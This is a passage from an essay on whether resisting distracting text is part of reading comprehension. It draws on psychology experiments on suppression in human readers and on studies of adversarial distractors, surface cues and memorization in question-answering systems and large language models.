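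In her best-known experiment, published in 1990, adults read a sentence such as "He dug with a spade" and then decided whether the word "ace" was related to it. The correct answer was no, but "spade" is also a suit of playing cards. If people took longer to reject "ace" after this sentence than after "He dug with a shovel", the card meaning was presumably still active. When "ace" appeared immediately, both skilled and less skilled comprehenders took longer. When it appeared 850 milliseconds later, only the less skilled comprehenders did, according to Henderson (2013), *Accessing, integrating and inhibiting word meaning in poor comprehenders*.

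Gernsbacher and a colleague then found the same weakness in other tasks. Less skilled comprehenders had more trouble suppressing "rose" after reading "rows", and more trouble ignoring words printed over pictures. But they used context to activate the right meaning even more strongly than skilled comprehenders did, so Gernsbacher concluded that their problem was with suppression.

Gernsbacher's finding looks much like the failures on Adversarial SQuAD, where a superficial match also makes a wrong answer attractive and the context should rule it out. But she measured a delay in rejecting a word, which is a milder failure than giving the wrong answer. She also regards suppression as a general mechanism. People who understood written and spoken stories well tended to understand stories told in pictures well, too. If the same mechanism serves all three, reading may depend on suppression the way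 it depends on memory. In that case, a test of suppression would not be a reading test, just as a memory test is not.

McNamara (1997), in *Comprehension Skill*, offers an explanation of the spade experiment that doesn't involve suppression. She simulated three versions of Kintsch's model that differed only in how much related knowledge the sentence about digging activated, for example that people dig in dirt and in gardens. The correct meaning of "spade" ended up highly active in all three, between 0.97 and 1.00. The card meaning ended at 0.198 in the version with the most knowledge, 0.268 in the middle one and 0.491 in the one with the least. It faded because activation went to the ideas that had the most connections with one another, not because anything in the model suppressed it. McNamara designed these small networks by hand and aimed to match the general pattern of the data, not the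 actual reaction times.

Henderson's experiments with children partly support her. Henderson studied poor comprehenders aged 8 to 11, who read words accurately but have trouble understanding text, and compared them with children of the same age and with younger children of similar vocabulary. The children heard a sentence such as "John fished from the bank" and then named a picture that fitted either the river or the money meaning of "bank". If a child names the picture faster than after a control sentence, the child presumably still has that meaning in mind.

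| One second after the sentence | Faster for the right meaning | Faster for the wrong meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Poor comprehenders | 29 ms (not significant) | 92 ms |
| Same age | 89 ms | none |
| Same vocabulary | 57 ms | none |

The right meaning had faded for the poor comprehenders, whereas both meanings should have stayed active if weak suppression were their only problem. When they heard "bank" on its own, they activated only the common meaning, even though a separate check showed that they knew the other. The comparison groups briefly activated both. Henderson therefore attributes the problem to weak access to less common meanings, which looks like a failure to ignore the wrong one.

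If McNamara and Henderson are right, the evidence for a separate ability to suppress irrelevant information is weaker, but distractibility is a better sign of poor comprehension, because people get distracted when they have understood too little of the text. If Gernsbacher is right, a reader who knows a lot and uses context well could still do badly because of weak suppression, and a tester who saw only the wrong answers could not tell that this was the cause.

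Evidence from adults is no clearer. *Executive Functioning in Different Types of Reading Disabilities* describes the common hypothesis that inhibition keeps irrelevant information out of working memory while a reader builds a model of the text. But in *Low literacy skills in adults can be largely explained by basic linguistic and domain-general predictors*, neither attention nor inhibition predicted how well adults with low literacy understood texts. Both correlated with most of the language skills in the study, so the language tests may already have accounted for their effect.

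### Distracted readers, relevance and filters

*Age and Reading* (Connelly, Hasher and Zacks, 1991) reports an experiment that came close to a distractor-added test for people. In it, 24 students and 24 older adults (average age 69) read stories of about 125 words aloud. In half of the stories, words related to the story interrupted the text every four or five words. The story was in italics and the distracting words were in upright type. The experimenters told everyone to ignore the upright words. Each story had four questions, each with six possible answers, one of which was a distracting word.

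Both groups read more slowly with the distracting words, got fewer answers right and chose a distracting word as their answer more often. The same competent readers did better on stories without the distracting words, and each story appeared equally often with and without them, so the stories themselves did not cause the difference.

The older adults slowed down much more than the students, although the two groups had similar vocabulary scores. This suggests that susceptibility to distraction can change while knowledge of language stays the same. But among the older adults, those with lower verbal ability slowed down more (a correlation of −0.545). Distraction also didn't cause the older adults to lose significantly more correct answers than the students. The experiment is probably better evidence that distraction disturbs the process of reading than that it leaves comprehension intact. Its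 60 interruptions in a short story are also a much heavier burden than one sentence at the end of a paragraph.

Another argument against inclusion is that a distractor breaks an agreement between writer and reader. The philosopher Paul Grice held that people in a conversation expect what others tell them to be relevant. A reader who finds the Jeff Dean sentence at the end of a passage about Super Bowl records may reasonably assume that it is relevant, and perhaps that "Champ Bowl" is a mistake for "Super Bowl".

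But even this charitable reader ends up with a jersey number from a different game, which doesn't answer the question. Grice's principle explains why a reader would spend time on the added sentence, but not why they would give the wrong answer. Most sentences in an ordinary paragraph are useless for any given question, so a sentence can be relevant to the passage without being relevant to the question. The objection is more serious when the added text contradicts the passage, because then a trusting reader has no obvious way to decide which statement to believe.

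A system could remove distractors without understanding them. For example, a program could flag sentences such as "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution" as unlikely English and delete them. Critics can also use this to argue that ignoring distractors isn't part of comprehension, but it doesn't show that a reader can comprehend a text without being able to ignore them. A calculator adds correctly without understanding numbers, but a pupil who can't add still lacks part of that understanding.

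### Three test cases

Three imaginary readers help to separate these claims.

| Reader | Has a situation model? | Knows the specified content? | Meets the three conditions for competence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful reader whom a distractor fools once, in haste | Yes, if the slip came after the reading | Yes | Yes, since errors can happen |
| A program that deletes the last sentence and matches keywords | No | No | No |
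| A reader whom nothing distracts but who cannot draw an inference | No | Only what the text states | Yes for copying answers, no for wider tasks |

Suppose the careful reader finishes the Elway passage, runs short of time and writes down "Jeff Dean" because it is the final name on the page. When a friend repeats the question a minute later, the reader says "John Elway" and can explain that the 37 was on Dean's jersey. She clearly understood the passage, so comprehension does not require giving the right answer every time.

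The case is different if, in her haste, she only skimmed the passage. Ray Choudhury and colleagues mention that people often skim to save effort, and that superficial cues can mislead even capable students. If she skimmed, she may never have connected Elway with his age, and then she did not comprehend the passage on that occasion, although she has the ability to. A single wrong answer isn't enough to tell whether she skimmed or made a slip of the pen, but we can tell from her answer to the friend.

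The program that deletes the last sentence shows that robustness is not sufficient for comprehension. It can also score higher on the items that were supposed to be harder. Suppose each passage has five sentences, the answer is equally likely to be in any of them, and keyword matching finds it 70% of the time when its sentence is still there. On clean items, the program deletes the answer a fifth of the time, so it scores 0.8 × 70% = 56%. When a distractor is added at the end, the program deletes only the distractor and scores 70%.

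Human readers suppress material according to what the context requires, whereas the program would delete the last sentence even if it contained the answer. Skilled readers quickly drop the card meaning of "spade" when the sentence is about digging, but *Reading Skill and Suppression Revisited* reports that they are also faster than less skilled readers to accept the other meaning when the task calls for it.

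A reader could ignore every distractor and answer literal questions correctly, yet still not comprehend a story in the sense of Sugawara and colleagues or Dunietz and colleagues. She could say that the princess climbed out of the window, and keep that answer when a sentence about a duchess was added, but be unable to say what would have happened if the mother had been awake. She could still get a perfect score on Adversarial SQuAD. Some real readers come fairly close to this. McNamara cites work by the psychologist Jane Oakhill, who found that children with good word reading but poor comprehension differed from others mainly on questions that required an inference, and less on questions about what the text stated outright.

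On McNamara's account, people who ignore distractors well but infer poorly should be rare, because the knowledge that supports inferences also makes wrong meanings fade. A machine need not have this link, since a developer can train it to resist added sentences without training it to infer.

None of these cases shows that someone could understand a passage and still be unable to reject a competing distractor in it. Such a case would require a reader who has plenty of time, checks the text and still believes that Jeff Dean was the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. But that reader has misunderstood the passage, whichever definition we use. So understanding a text that contains a competing distractor does seem to require being able to reject it on reflection, though it doesn't require answering correctly at first.

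This argument doesn't apply to every kind of added text. A paragraph about rainfall contains no competing answer, so a reader who loses her place in it has a problem with attention, and she may understand every sentence she reads. AddAny's strings test comprehension even less, because they don't state anything a system could misunderstand.

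## How a system can answer from surface cues

A system can answer "John Elway" without working out that he was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. It only has to find a person's name near the words "Super Bowl XXXIII", which appear in both the question and the passage.

Shared wording is a surface cue because it predicts the answer in the test data but would stop doing so if the meaning changed and the wording stayed. If we change "John Elway, who led the Broncos" to "John Elway, whose backup led the Broncos" and leave the rest of the sentence as it is, all the shared words remain, but Elway is no longer the answer. The fact that Elway himself was 38 in that game is not a surface cue, because it can't remain in the passage once the meaning has changed.

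### Overlap, answer type and position

In SQuAD, word overlap with the question often identifies the sentence that contains the answer. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, looked for the sentence in each passage that shared the most words with the question, ignoring common words and differences in word endings. That sentence contained the answer to 76.3% of the questions, although the average passage had just over five sentences. The BiDAF model's F1 score was 80.6 on those questions and 66.4 on the others.

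A system can also narrow the choice by answer type. One SQuAD question asks when hackers got into the Sony Pictures e-mail system, and the passage contains only one date, November 2014. A system that matches "when" to a date can ignore the rest of the question. To find out how often this works, Sugawara and colleagues gave BiDAF only the beginning of each question. Its F1 was 77.2 with the full question, 44.6 with the first four words, 25.0 with the first two and 14.9 with the first one. The four-word score probably reflects more than answer type, since four words can include part of the question's subject.

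Both shortcuts failed on only 15.7% of the questions, meaning that BiDAF could not answer them from two words and the sentence most similar to the question did not contain the answer. BiDAF's F1 on these questions was 45.2. They may also be hard for other reasons, since they more often required outside knowledge or information from several sentences.

The same study ran BiDAF on the AddSent items. In 65.7% of them, the answer was still in the sentence most similar to the question. On those items, BiDAF scored 58.2 with the whole passage and 81.1 with only that sentence. So distractors often misled BiDAF even though they shared no more words with the question than the sentence containing the answer did. BiDAF must have used something looser than a count of identical words, as it seems to have done with Jeff Dean.

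The answer's position can also be a cue. According to *Look at the First Sentence* (2020), the answer is in the first sentence of the passage for 28,263 of SQuAD's 87,599 training questions, or about 32%. This cue is weak, but a system can learn to depend on it if the training data make it stronger. The study showed this by training models only on questions whose answers were in the first sentence.

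Sometimes a system can answer with the question or the passage missing. When it can, a cue in the remaining text or in the system's memory must have pointed to the answer.

### The type-and-keyword heuristic

Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, describe a heuristic that combines answer type and word overlap. A simple version has four steps:

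1. Work out the type of answer from the question word, or from the noun that follows "what" or "which".
2. List the phrases in the passage that fit this type.
3. Count the question's content words near each phrase.
4. Answer with the phrase that has the highest count.

The Elway question asks for the name of a quarterback, so the answer must be a person. Its content words are "name", "quarterback", "38", "Super", "Bowl" and "XXXIII". In the table, a word counts as near a person's name if both are in the same sentence.

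| Candidate | Exact matches | Near matches | Exact count | Count with near matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peyton Manning | quarterback, Super, Bowl | none | 3 | 3 |
| John Elway | Super, Bowl, XXXIII, 38 | none | 4 | 4 |
| Jeff Dean (added) | quarterback, Bowl | Champ, XXXIV, 37 | 2 | 5 |

Before the distractor is added, the heuristic chooses Elway by four matches to three. It doesn't determine who was 38, and would still choose Elway if the passage said that his backup was 38.

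After the insertion, the heuristic still chooses Elway if only exact matches count. If a near match also counts, as a fraction c of an exact one, Dean scores 2 + 3c and overtakes Elway once c is above two thirds. Weissenborn and colleagues' model does give credit for near matches, which it finds by comparing GloVe word vectors. Jia and Liang's program also used GloVe to choose its substitutes for names and numbers, so the distractor's substitutes are likely to be near matches.

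The model also uses windows of 5, 10 and 20 words on each side of a candidate, instead of whole sentences. The shortest window favors Dean because "Quarterback" is right next to his name, while the first shared word after Elway's name is eight words away.

This model, which ignores most word order, reached an F1 of 56.2 on SQuAD. Weissenborn and colleagues then built FastQA, which reads the words in order and also receives a mark on every passage word that appears in the question. FastQA scored 77.1 on the test set, against 77.3 for BiDAF, a more complicated system. Adding a yes-or-no version of this mark to a plain network raised its F1 from 58.2 to 71.8.

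They also inspected FastQA's answers by hand. The heuristic could account for 44 of 50 correct answers and about 35 of 55 errors. The correct answers are weak evidence that FastQA used the heuristic, because a system that understood the passage would have given them too. The errors are better evidence. For example, when asked which religion the Yuan government discouraged in order to support Buddhism, FastQA answered "Tibetan", from the phrase "Tibetan Buddhism", instead of "Taoism".

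### Removing the question or the passage

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested whether systems needed both the question and the passage. They made two reduced versions of each of five datasets. The question-only version replaced each passage with random words and, where the answer had to come from the passage, scattered the possible answers among them. The passage-only version kept each passage and its answer but paired them with a random question. Kaushik and Lipton then ran the same types of neural network on the full and reduced versions.

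The bAbI dataset consists of 20 artificial tasks with very short texts generated from templates. Models given only the passage scored above 50% on 14 of them. On task 3, the passage-only model scored 60%, while the model given both the passage and the question scored only 39%. On task 18, the question-only model scored 91%, and the model given both scored 93%. Some bAbI tasks have only a few possible answers, so 50% is not always far above guessing, but guessing does not easily explain the results on tasks 3 and 18.

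The other datasets varied widely. In the Children's Book Test, a system reads 20 sentences from a story and fills in a word missing from the next one. In Who-did-What, the system fills in a name missing from a news article, using a second article about the same events. The CNN dataset also uses news articles but replaces the names with codes.

| Dataset | Question and passage | Question only | Passage only |
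|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, verbs | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

Kaushik and Lipton call SQuAD unusually carefully designed, and systems do score low on it when given only the question or only the paragraph. But this is partly because of the format. If five questions about one paragraph have five different answers, a system that can't see the question can't tell which answer to give. A system given only the question has to pick a span from the gibberish that replaces the paragraph.

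The check also can't detect word matching, because matching requires both the question and the passage. A program that only matched words would fail when either was removed but could still do well on the full version. SQuAD's results therefore show that systems need both texts, but don't show that they need to understand either one.

### Scrambled sentences and missing paragraphs

To detect matching, researchers have to keep both the question and the passage but damage the meaning. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) did this in 12 ways on ten datasets in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*. If a model answers a question correctly both before and after they remove the information that a skill depends on, they conclude that the question doesn't require that skill.

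These are BERT-large's F1 scores on SQuAD, first after training on normal text and then after training on text damaged in the same way.

| Change to the passage | Trained on normal text | Trained on damaged text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | |
| Sentences in random order | 90.3 | |
| Function words such as "the" and "of" removed | 80.7 | 85.4 |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 62.1 | 82.4 |
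| All words in the passage shuffled | 35.9 | 68.0 |

The 82.4 is the most striking score because shuffling the words of a sentence usually destroys the information about who did what to whom, yet BERT could still answer most questions. The shuffling was not quite complete. To keep the answer in one piece, Sugawara and colleagues cut each sentence into pieces as long as the answer and shuffled those, so a phrase such as "Super Bowl" could stay intact when the answer was two words long.

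If a model can answer a question from shuffled text, the question doesn't require word order, but a model's failure doesn't show that word order is necessary, because a different model might succeed.

The study also has a result in favor of distractors, which made pattern matching much less useful. Sugawara and colleagues replaced every word with a code for its part of speech and an identifying number, so that BERT could match repeated words but not use their meanings. On HotpotQA, a set of questions written to require two paragraphs, BERT still scored 56.4 when given only the relevant paragraphs. Adding the usual eight distractor paragraphs lowered its score to 16.8. On normal text, the distractors lowered its score much less, from 76.3 to 63.6.

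Distractor paragraphs leave other cues intact. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019), Min, Wallace and colleagues built a BERT model that reads each HotpotQA paragraph separately, so it cannot combine facts from different paragraphs. It takes its answer from the paragraph that seems most likely to contain one. It scored 67.08 F1, while the best systems of the time scored just under 70.

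One question asks for the former name of the animal that a particular nature reserve was set up to protect. The reader is meant to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, and from another that people used to call bonobos pygmy chimpanzees. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can find the answer there without using the paragraph about the reserve.

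Min and colleagues examined 100 "bridge" questions, in which one paragraph is supposed to lead to the other. Only 27 required both paragraphs. In another 35, the distractors offered no rival answer of the right type. A further 26 contained more information than a reader needed, and 8 were single-step questions to begin with. They excluded the last 4 because of faulty answers. The model did much worse, close to chance, on many questions that compare two things, such as which of two writers was born first.

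When the distractors were replaced with paragraphs that the model wrongly rated as likely to contain the answer, its F1 fell to 46.84. Retraining it with distractors of this kind raised its F1 back to 60.10. The retrained model still couldn't combine paragraphs, so it must have used other cues.

### The same checks on large language models

Large language models may also remember the answer. In Jenkins, Vinayak and Hu (2026), *GRASP*, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 53.2 F1 on HotpotQA without any passages and only 70.2 with passages from a single search. On MuSiQue, which has stricter controls against shortcuts, the scores were 29.1 and 46.6. Jenkins and colleagues attribute much of the HotpotQA result to memorized facts. Memorization affects the test much as surface cues in the passage do, because the model can be right without reading.

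Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, removed the questions that a model could answer without the passage. They then tested models on later versions of the Wikipedia passages, which editors had changed without removing the answers. Models generally did worse the more a passage differed from the version in their training data, while people's accuracy showed no consistent decline. On yes-or-no questions, one OLMo 2 model's accuracy fell from 71.1% to 12.5%. 12.5% is far below chance, probably because the filter had left only questions the model had answered wrongly without the passage. If so, the model often gave the same wrong answer after reading the passage.

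Using recent news is a simpler way to avoid memorized answers. For *OKBench* (2025), annotators chose the correct option 10% of the time before reading the article and every time afterwards. Most models with more than about 3 or 4 billion parameters came close to a perfect score when given the article. This rules out memory as the main explanation, but the models could still have answered by matching words.

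*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) also repeated the shuffling tests, but on written reasoning for competition mathematics problems. With all the words scrambled, DeepSeek-V3.1 could still extract the correct answer 89.67% of the time. This shows that current models can get a lot out of disordered text, but written reasoning often states its own answer, so the result may not carry over to reading passages.

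In multiple-choice tests, researchers can hide the question and show a model only the options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) did this with 12 language models. GPT-5 chose correctly 55.7% of the time on ARC, a set of school science questions where guessing gives about 25%. *BenchMarker* (2026) uses this method to flag questions that at least two of three strong models can answer from the options alone.

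Balepur and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning to see how they chose answers without seeing the question. Some of the reasoning was shallow. Given "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle", Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine, reasoning that it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which was also a correct answer, the model chose the bottle. But models often tried to work out the missing question and then answer it. When they tried this on ARC, their guess matched the real question's meaning 83% of the time if they chose correctly and 9% of the time if they chose wrongly. The written reasoning may not faithfully record how a model reached its answer, although it passed three checks.

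So a model that answers correctly with part of the input missing may be using real knowledge. Its success also doesn't show how it answers when given the full input. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that a model that can use a shortcut won't necessarily use it when it also has the question.

### When people use the same cues

People use these cues too. Someone asked who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII will probably scan the page for "XXXIII", and anyone asked a "when" question will look for a date. Knowing that a "when" question needs a time as its answer is part of understanding it, and scanning for a rare word is a sensible way to decide where to read carefully, so it would be strange to call either one a failure to understand.

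People can also answer many of the damaged items. In a small check by Sugawara and colleagues, using 20 SQuAD questions that BERT had answered correctly, people found a reasonable basis for answering 70% of them after the words in each sentence were shuffled. BERT scored 70.5 on the same items. When Min and colleagues hid one of the two necessary paragraphs, people's F1 on HotpotQA bridge questions fell only from 87.37 to 82.06. These results show that the questions don't require full comprehension, but someone who answers them may still be capable of it, as these people presumably were.

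Questions on which a surface cue conflicts with the meaning can show whether a system relies on the cue. Suppose a cue points to the correct answer on 90 of 100 questions. A program that uses only the cue scores 90, and a reader who understands 90% of the questions, whatever the cue suggests, also scores about 90. On the ten questions where the cue is wrong, the program gets none right and the reader gets about nine. The overall score can't distinguish them because the cue and the meaning agree on most questions.

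The Jeff Dean sentence creates a conflict of this kind, but ordinary passages contain such conflicts too. One SQuAD passage gives the dates of both the record high and the record low temperature in Fresno. When asked for the date of the record low, FastQA gave the date of the record high. Both dates are the right type of answer and appear near the right words, so a reader has to notice which record each date belongs to.

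## Whether a lower score with distractors shows a lack of understanding

When the BiDAF ensemble changed its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean, Jia and Liang took this as a sign that it had not really understood the text. The inference depends on four premises:

- The added sentence leaves the correct answer unchanged.
- A competent reader would still give that answer.
- The added sentence caused the system to change its answer.
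- The best explanation for this effect is that the system matches words instead of following their meaning.

If all four premises hold, the error is good evidence that the system lacks understanding, but not proof, because the best available explanation can still be wrong. One premise can fail while the others hold. For example, a study with flawless items may still reveal little about understanding because its added text contains nothing the system could misread.

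### Whether the correct answer stays the same

If the added sentence changes the correct answer, a system may lose points for reading well. Jia and Liang found one such item among the 100 failures they checked. With a sample of that size, the true share among all failures could be as high as about 5%. AddSent lowered the sixteen systems' scores by 39 points on average, so such items could explain only about 2 of those points.

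Distractors that a language model writes need more checking. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* creates them by changing a detail in a question and having GPT-4 write two paragraphs that answer the changed question. One question asks for the capacity of the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. The program changed "home" to "playoff", and GPT-4 invented a Maple Leaf Arena with room for 4,500 spectators. The original answer is still correct, but a reader who knows hockey might hesitate, since teams usually play some playoff games at home.

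The researchers read all 132 items in which the changed detail was an ordinary word like this one, and discarded 13 because the new paragraphs caused a contradiction. They found no contradictions in a sample of 100 items in which the changed detail was a name. So perhaps a tenth of the ordinary-word items were faulty before this check, a far higher share than in Adversarial SQuAD.

Lee and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, rather than people, to check their items, and it rejected 2.7% of them. Gemini also wrote many of the distractors and was one of the models tested. This is a weaker safeguard than human checking, because a model may miss the same details when it checks an item as when it answers one.

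### What a competent reader would do

People scored 3.4 points lower with a random added sentence in Jia and Liang's control test, so an added sentence can affect even competent readers. The premise should only be that it affects them much less than it affects the system.

*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", the habit of scoring nonhumans against an inflated idea of human competence. Critics seldom examine the human standard as skeptically as they examine a machine's performance. This objection has little force against Adversarial SQuAD, because Jia and Liang tested people on the same items.

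People's ability to skip irrelevant text matters more in studies that add a lot of it. Lee and colleagues put 100 random documents or 20 random chat histories before a question, and most of their distractors were longer than 12,000 tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word.) A person would glance at the added text and skip most of it, but a language model has to process every token. We can't assume that people would answer just as well if they had to read everything.

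### Chance and unfamiliar input

The systems of 2017 mostly gave the same answer to the same input, so if an answer changed, the added sentence must have caused the change. They also took nearly all of their wrong answers from that sentence, so its content mattered, not just the extra length.

Current language models often choose at random among likely answers, which makes single comparisons unreliable. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, with or without a distractor. If a researcher asks each question once in each form, the model will go from right to wrong on about 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the questions, even though the distractor has no effect. About as many questions will go from wrong to right, so the average score will stay about the same. But if the researcher counts only the questions that the model got right without the distractor, its score will fall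 from 100% to about 80%.

Scores may also drop because the input is unfamiliar. Ordinary Wikipedia paragraphs rarely contain an off-topic sentence that imitates the question, so a system trained only on them has had little practice with distractors. When Jia and Liang retrained the BiDAF network with distractors, its score on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they put the distractor at the front of the paragraph and used new fake answers, the retrained network scored only 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the original.

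If models had scored lower only because distractors were unfamiliar, training on tens of thousands of them should have helped more when the distractor was in a different place. The training may have been too uniform to teach a general lesson, but people can reject sentences about Jeff Dean without any training, because understanding the question is enough.

People hear irrelevant remarks all their lives, and large language models have trained on web pages full of digressions and facts about similar people. Unfamiliarity with distractors is therefore a weaker explanation for these models' lower scores than for BiDAF's.

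Training can change how models respond to distractors. Lee and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model whose score on MuSiQue fell from 60.0 to 8.1 when misleading text was added. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to questions with distractors, the model scored 34.3, regaining about half of the loss. Supervised training, in which it learned to reproduce example answers, left it at 7.1. At least part of the drop therefore came from a behavior that reinforcement learning could change.

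### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, meaning what someone knows, from performance, meaning what they do when they use that knowledge. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that people who compare humans with machines neglect this distinction. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". People also get lost in sentences with several nested clauses because their memory is limited, even though they know the grammar.

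Firestone recommends removing the obstacle that may have caused a failure and testing again. Psychologists did this with babies, who drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. They measured how long babies look at objects, which doesn't depend on control of the hands, and found that babies look longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. So the babies apparently did know that things fall, and dropped their toys because of poor motor control.

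The same approach can confirm a lack of competence. Chimpanzees raised near people don't learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. To remove this obstacle, researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

*Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* uses the same distinction to reach the opposite conclusion. It argues that if we credit language models with the ability to combine facts from several texts, we should expect them to show it in edge cases as well as in most ordinary ones, as people do. A failure on an unusual distractor therefore counts against competence, even if the model usually answers correctly.

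These two uses of the distinction are compatible. A pupil who can add may slip on a long sum, while a pupil who has only memorized sums up to ten will fail on any sum beyond that. We can tell them apart by giving them more time, which should help only the first pupil. So we need to know what obstacle a distractor creates, and whether the errors disappear when that obstacle is removed.

Length may be one obstacle, but it can't explain the lower scores in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors*, which replaced existing paragraphs with slightly shorter ones (81 words on average instead of 96). GPT-3.5's F1 score still fell from 77.2 to 52.7. With four fake paragraphs, it fell from 78.5 to 43.1, a relative drop of 45%.

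Lack of time could also explain a lower score. The closest equivalent for a language model is the amount of reasoning it writes before answering. Lee and colleagues collected five answers to each question and sorted them by length. Longer reasoning was associated with higher accuracy on MuSiQue without distractors, but with lower accuracy when misleading text was added. This doesn't show that longer reasoning caused the errors, since the models may have written more because they were already confused. But if they only needed more time, we would expect longer reasoning to go with higher accuracy on the misleading text too.

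The errors also don't look like random slips. For tests without a scoring rule of this kind, Lee and colleagues by default allowed eight tries at each question and gave credit if any was right. If they scored MuSiQue this way, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 37.4 with misleading text means that it usually failed all eight tries at a question. A model with an even chance of a slip on each try would do that only 0.4% of the time. An obstacle present on every try could still cause these repeated failures.

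### Matching words or missing a detail

Word matching explains the errors of the 2017 systems well, since they did better on questions that repeated the passage's wording. Large language models seem to make a different mistake. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors* tested three of them on AddDoc, an older set of distractor paragraphs that resemble the wording of HotpotQA questions and had misled earlier models. The scores did not fall. Llama 2 70B, for example, scored 53.9 without these paragraphs and 54.6 with them.

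The same models did worse when the new paragraphs contained a rival chain of facts. One question asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 vehicular combat game by the company Bally Midway. The answer is Adam Dawes, who remade Spy Hunter. The fake paragraphs describe Road Blaster, a 1983 vehicular combat game by Atari, and a 2003 remake of it by Jonathan Fields. GPT-4 changed its answer from Dawes to Fields.

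To get this wrong answer, GPT-4 probably had to connect the two fake paragraphs, the same kind of step the question was meant to test. It missed that the game came from the wrong company. Of the four other language models, all except GPT-3.5 also lost more points when the fake paragraphs formed a connected chain than when they were unrelated.

GPT-4 made a reading error when it accepted a game that failed a condition stated in the question, but it would be misleading to say that it matched words instead of following their meaning. Its drop in score is evidence that it sometimes overlooks such conditions, which is a narrower claim than saying it doesn't understand what it reads.

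### Text with nothing to misread

Irrelevant text can help test the word-matching explanation because it contains no rival answer. A program that only matched words would be unaffected by a paragraph about rainfall that shared no words with the question. If irrelevant text lowers a system's score, something other than word matching must be the cause.

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested eight language models by putting meaningless text before each question. They made ten contexts, each with 10,000 tokens (about 21,000 characters) of pseudo-words built from random letters. They asked each question 20 times on its own and twice with each context. They turned reasoning off for most of the models and set it as low as possible for the others.

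Let sᵢ₀ be the probability that a model answers question i correctly on its own, and sᵢⱼ the probability that it does so after context j. With M contexts, the average change on question i is:

Δᵢ = (1/M) × Σⱼ sᵢⱼ − sᵢ₀

Instability is the average size of this change over all N questions, regardless of whether the model got better or worse:

Instability = (1/N) × Σᵢ |Δᵢ|

Worst-tail degradation is the average loss on the tenth of the questions where the model lost most. If m is a tenth of N, rounded up, and Δ₍₁₎ to Δ₍ₘ₎ are the m lowest changes, then:

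Worst-tail degradation = −(1/m) × (Δ₍₁₎ + … + Δ₍ₘ₎)

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of ten questions correctly. Adding the pseudo-words lowers that chance to zero on one question, raises it to 100% on another and leaves it unchanged on the other eight. The average change is zero, but instability is (0.5 + 0.5) / 10 = 10%, and worst-tail degradation is 50%.

Both measures can be above zero by chance. If a model gets a question right half the time, its accuracy on two sets of 20 answers will differ by about 13 percentage points on average, even if nothing has changed. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise from the answers without pseudo-words and subtracted it.

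The table shows all of GPT-5.5's results, along with the highest instability and the highest worst-tail degradation in the study. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice tests of academic knowledge, Humanity's Last Exam has very hard expert questions, and SimpleQA has questions with short factual answers. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Model and test | Score without pseudo-words | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
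|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.5, GPQA | 63.8 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 12.9 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5, SimpleQA | 50.0 | −0.9 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | 57.2 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |

GPT-5.5's average scores hardly changed, but it lost 10 to 12 points on the worst tenth of the questions in three of the tests. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest instability mostly because it improved. Its average gain of 8.5 points and instability of 13.6 imply gains of about 11 points and losses of about 2.5.

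Random letters cannot have taught Gemini any science, so its higher score doesn't show that it understood more. By the same reasoning, a lower score such as Mistral's doesn't show that a model understood less.

The kinds of errors are also evidence against misreading. Zhang and colleagues had a language model classify GPT-5.4's errors on questions where its accuracy changed by more than 20 points. On MMLU-Pro, 61.6% of the errors that appeared with the pseudo-words were mistakes in calculation, and only 6.3% came from solving the wrong problem. Solving the wrong problem accounted for 21.1% of the errors that disappeared.

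The pseudo-words did not consistently hurt different models on the same questions, although they should have if they had exposed questions that are hard to understand. On MMLU-Pro, the changes in performance had an average correlation of 0.00 between models, and the 10% of questions where each model got worse the most overlapped little more than chance would predict. The changes also did not depend on whether a question was ambiguous, but they were somewhat larger on questions where a model was already unsure of its answer (a correlation of 0.21).

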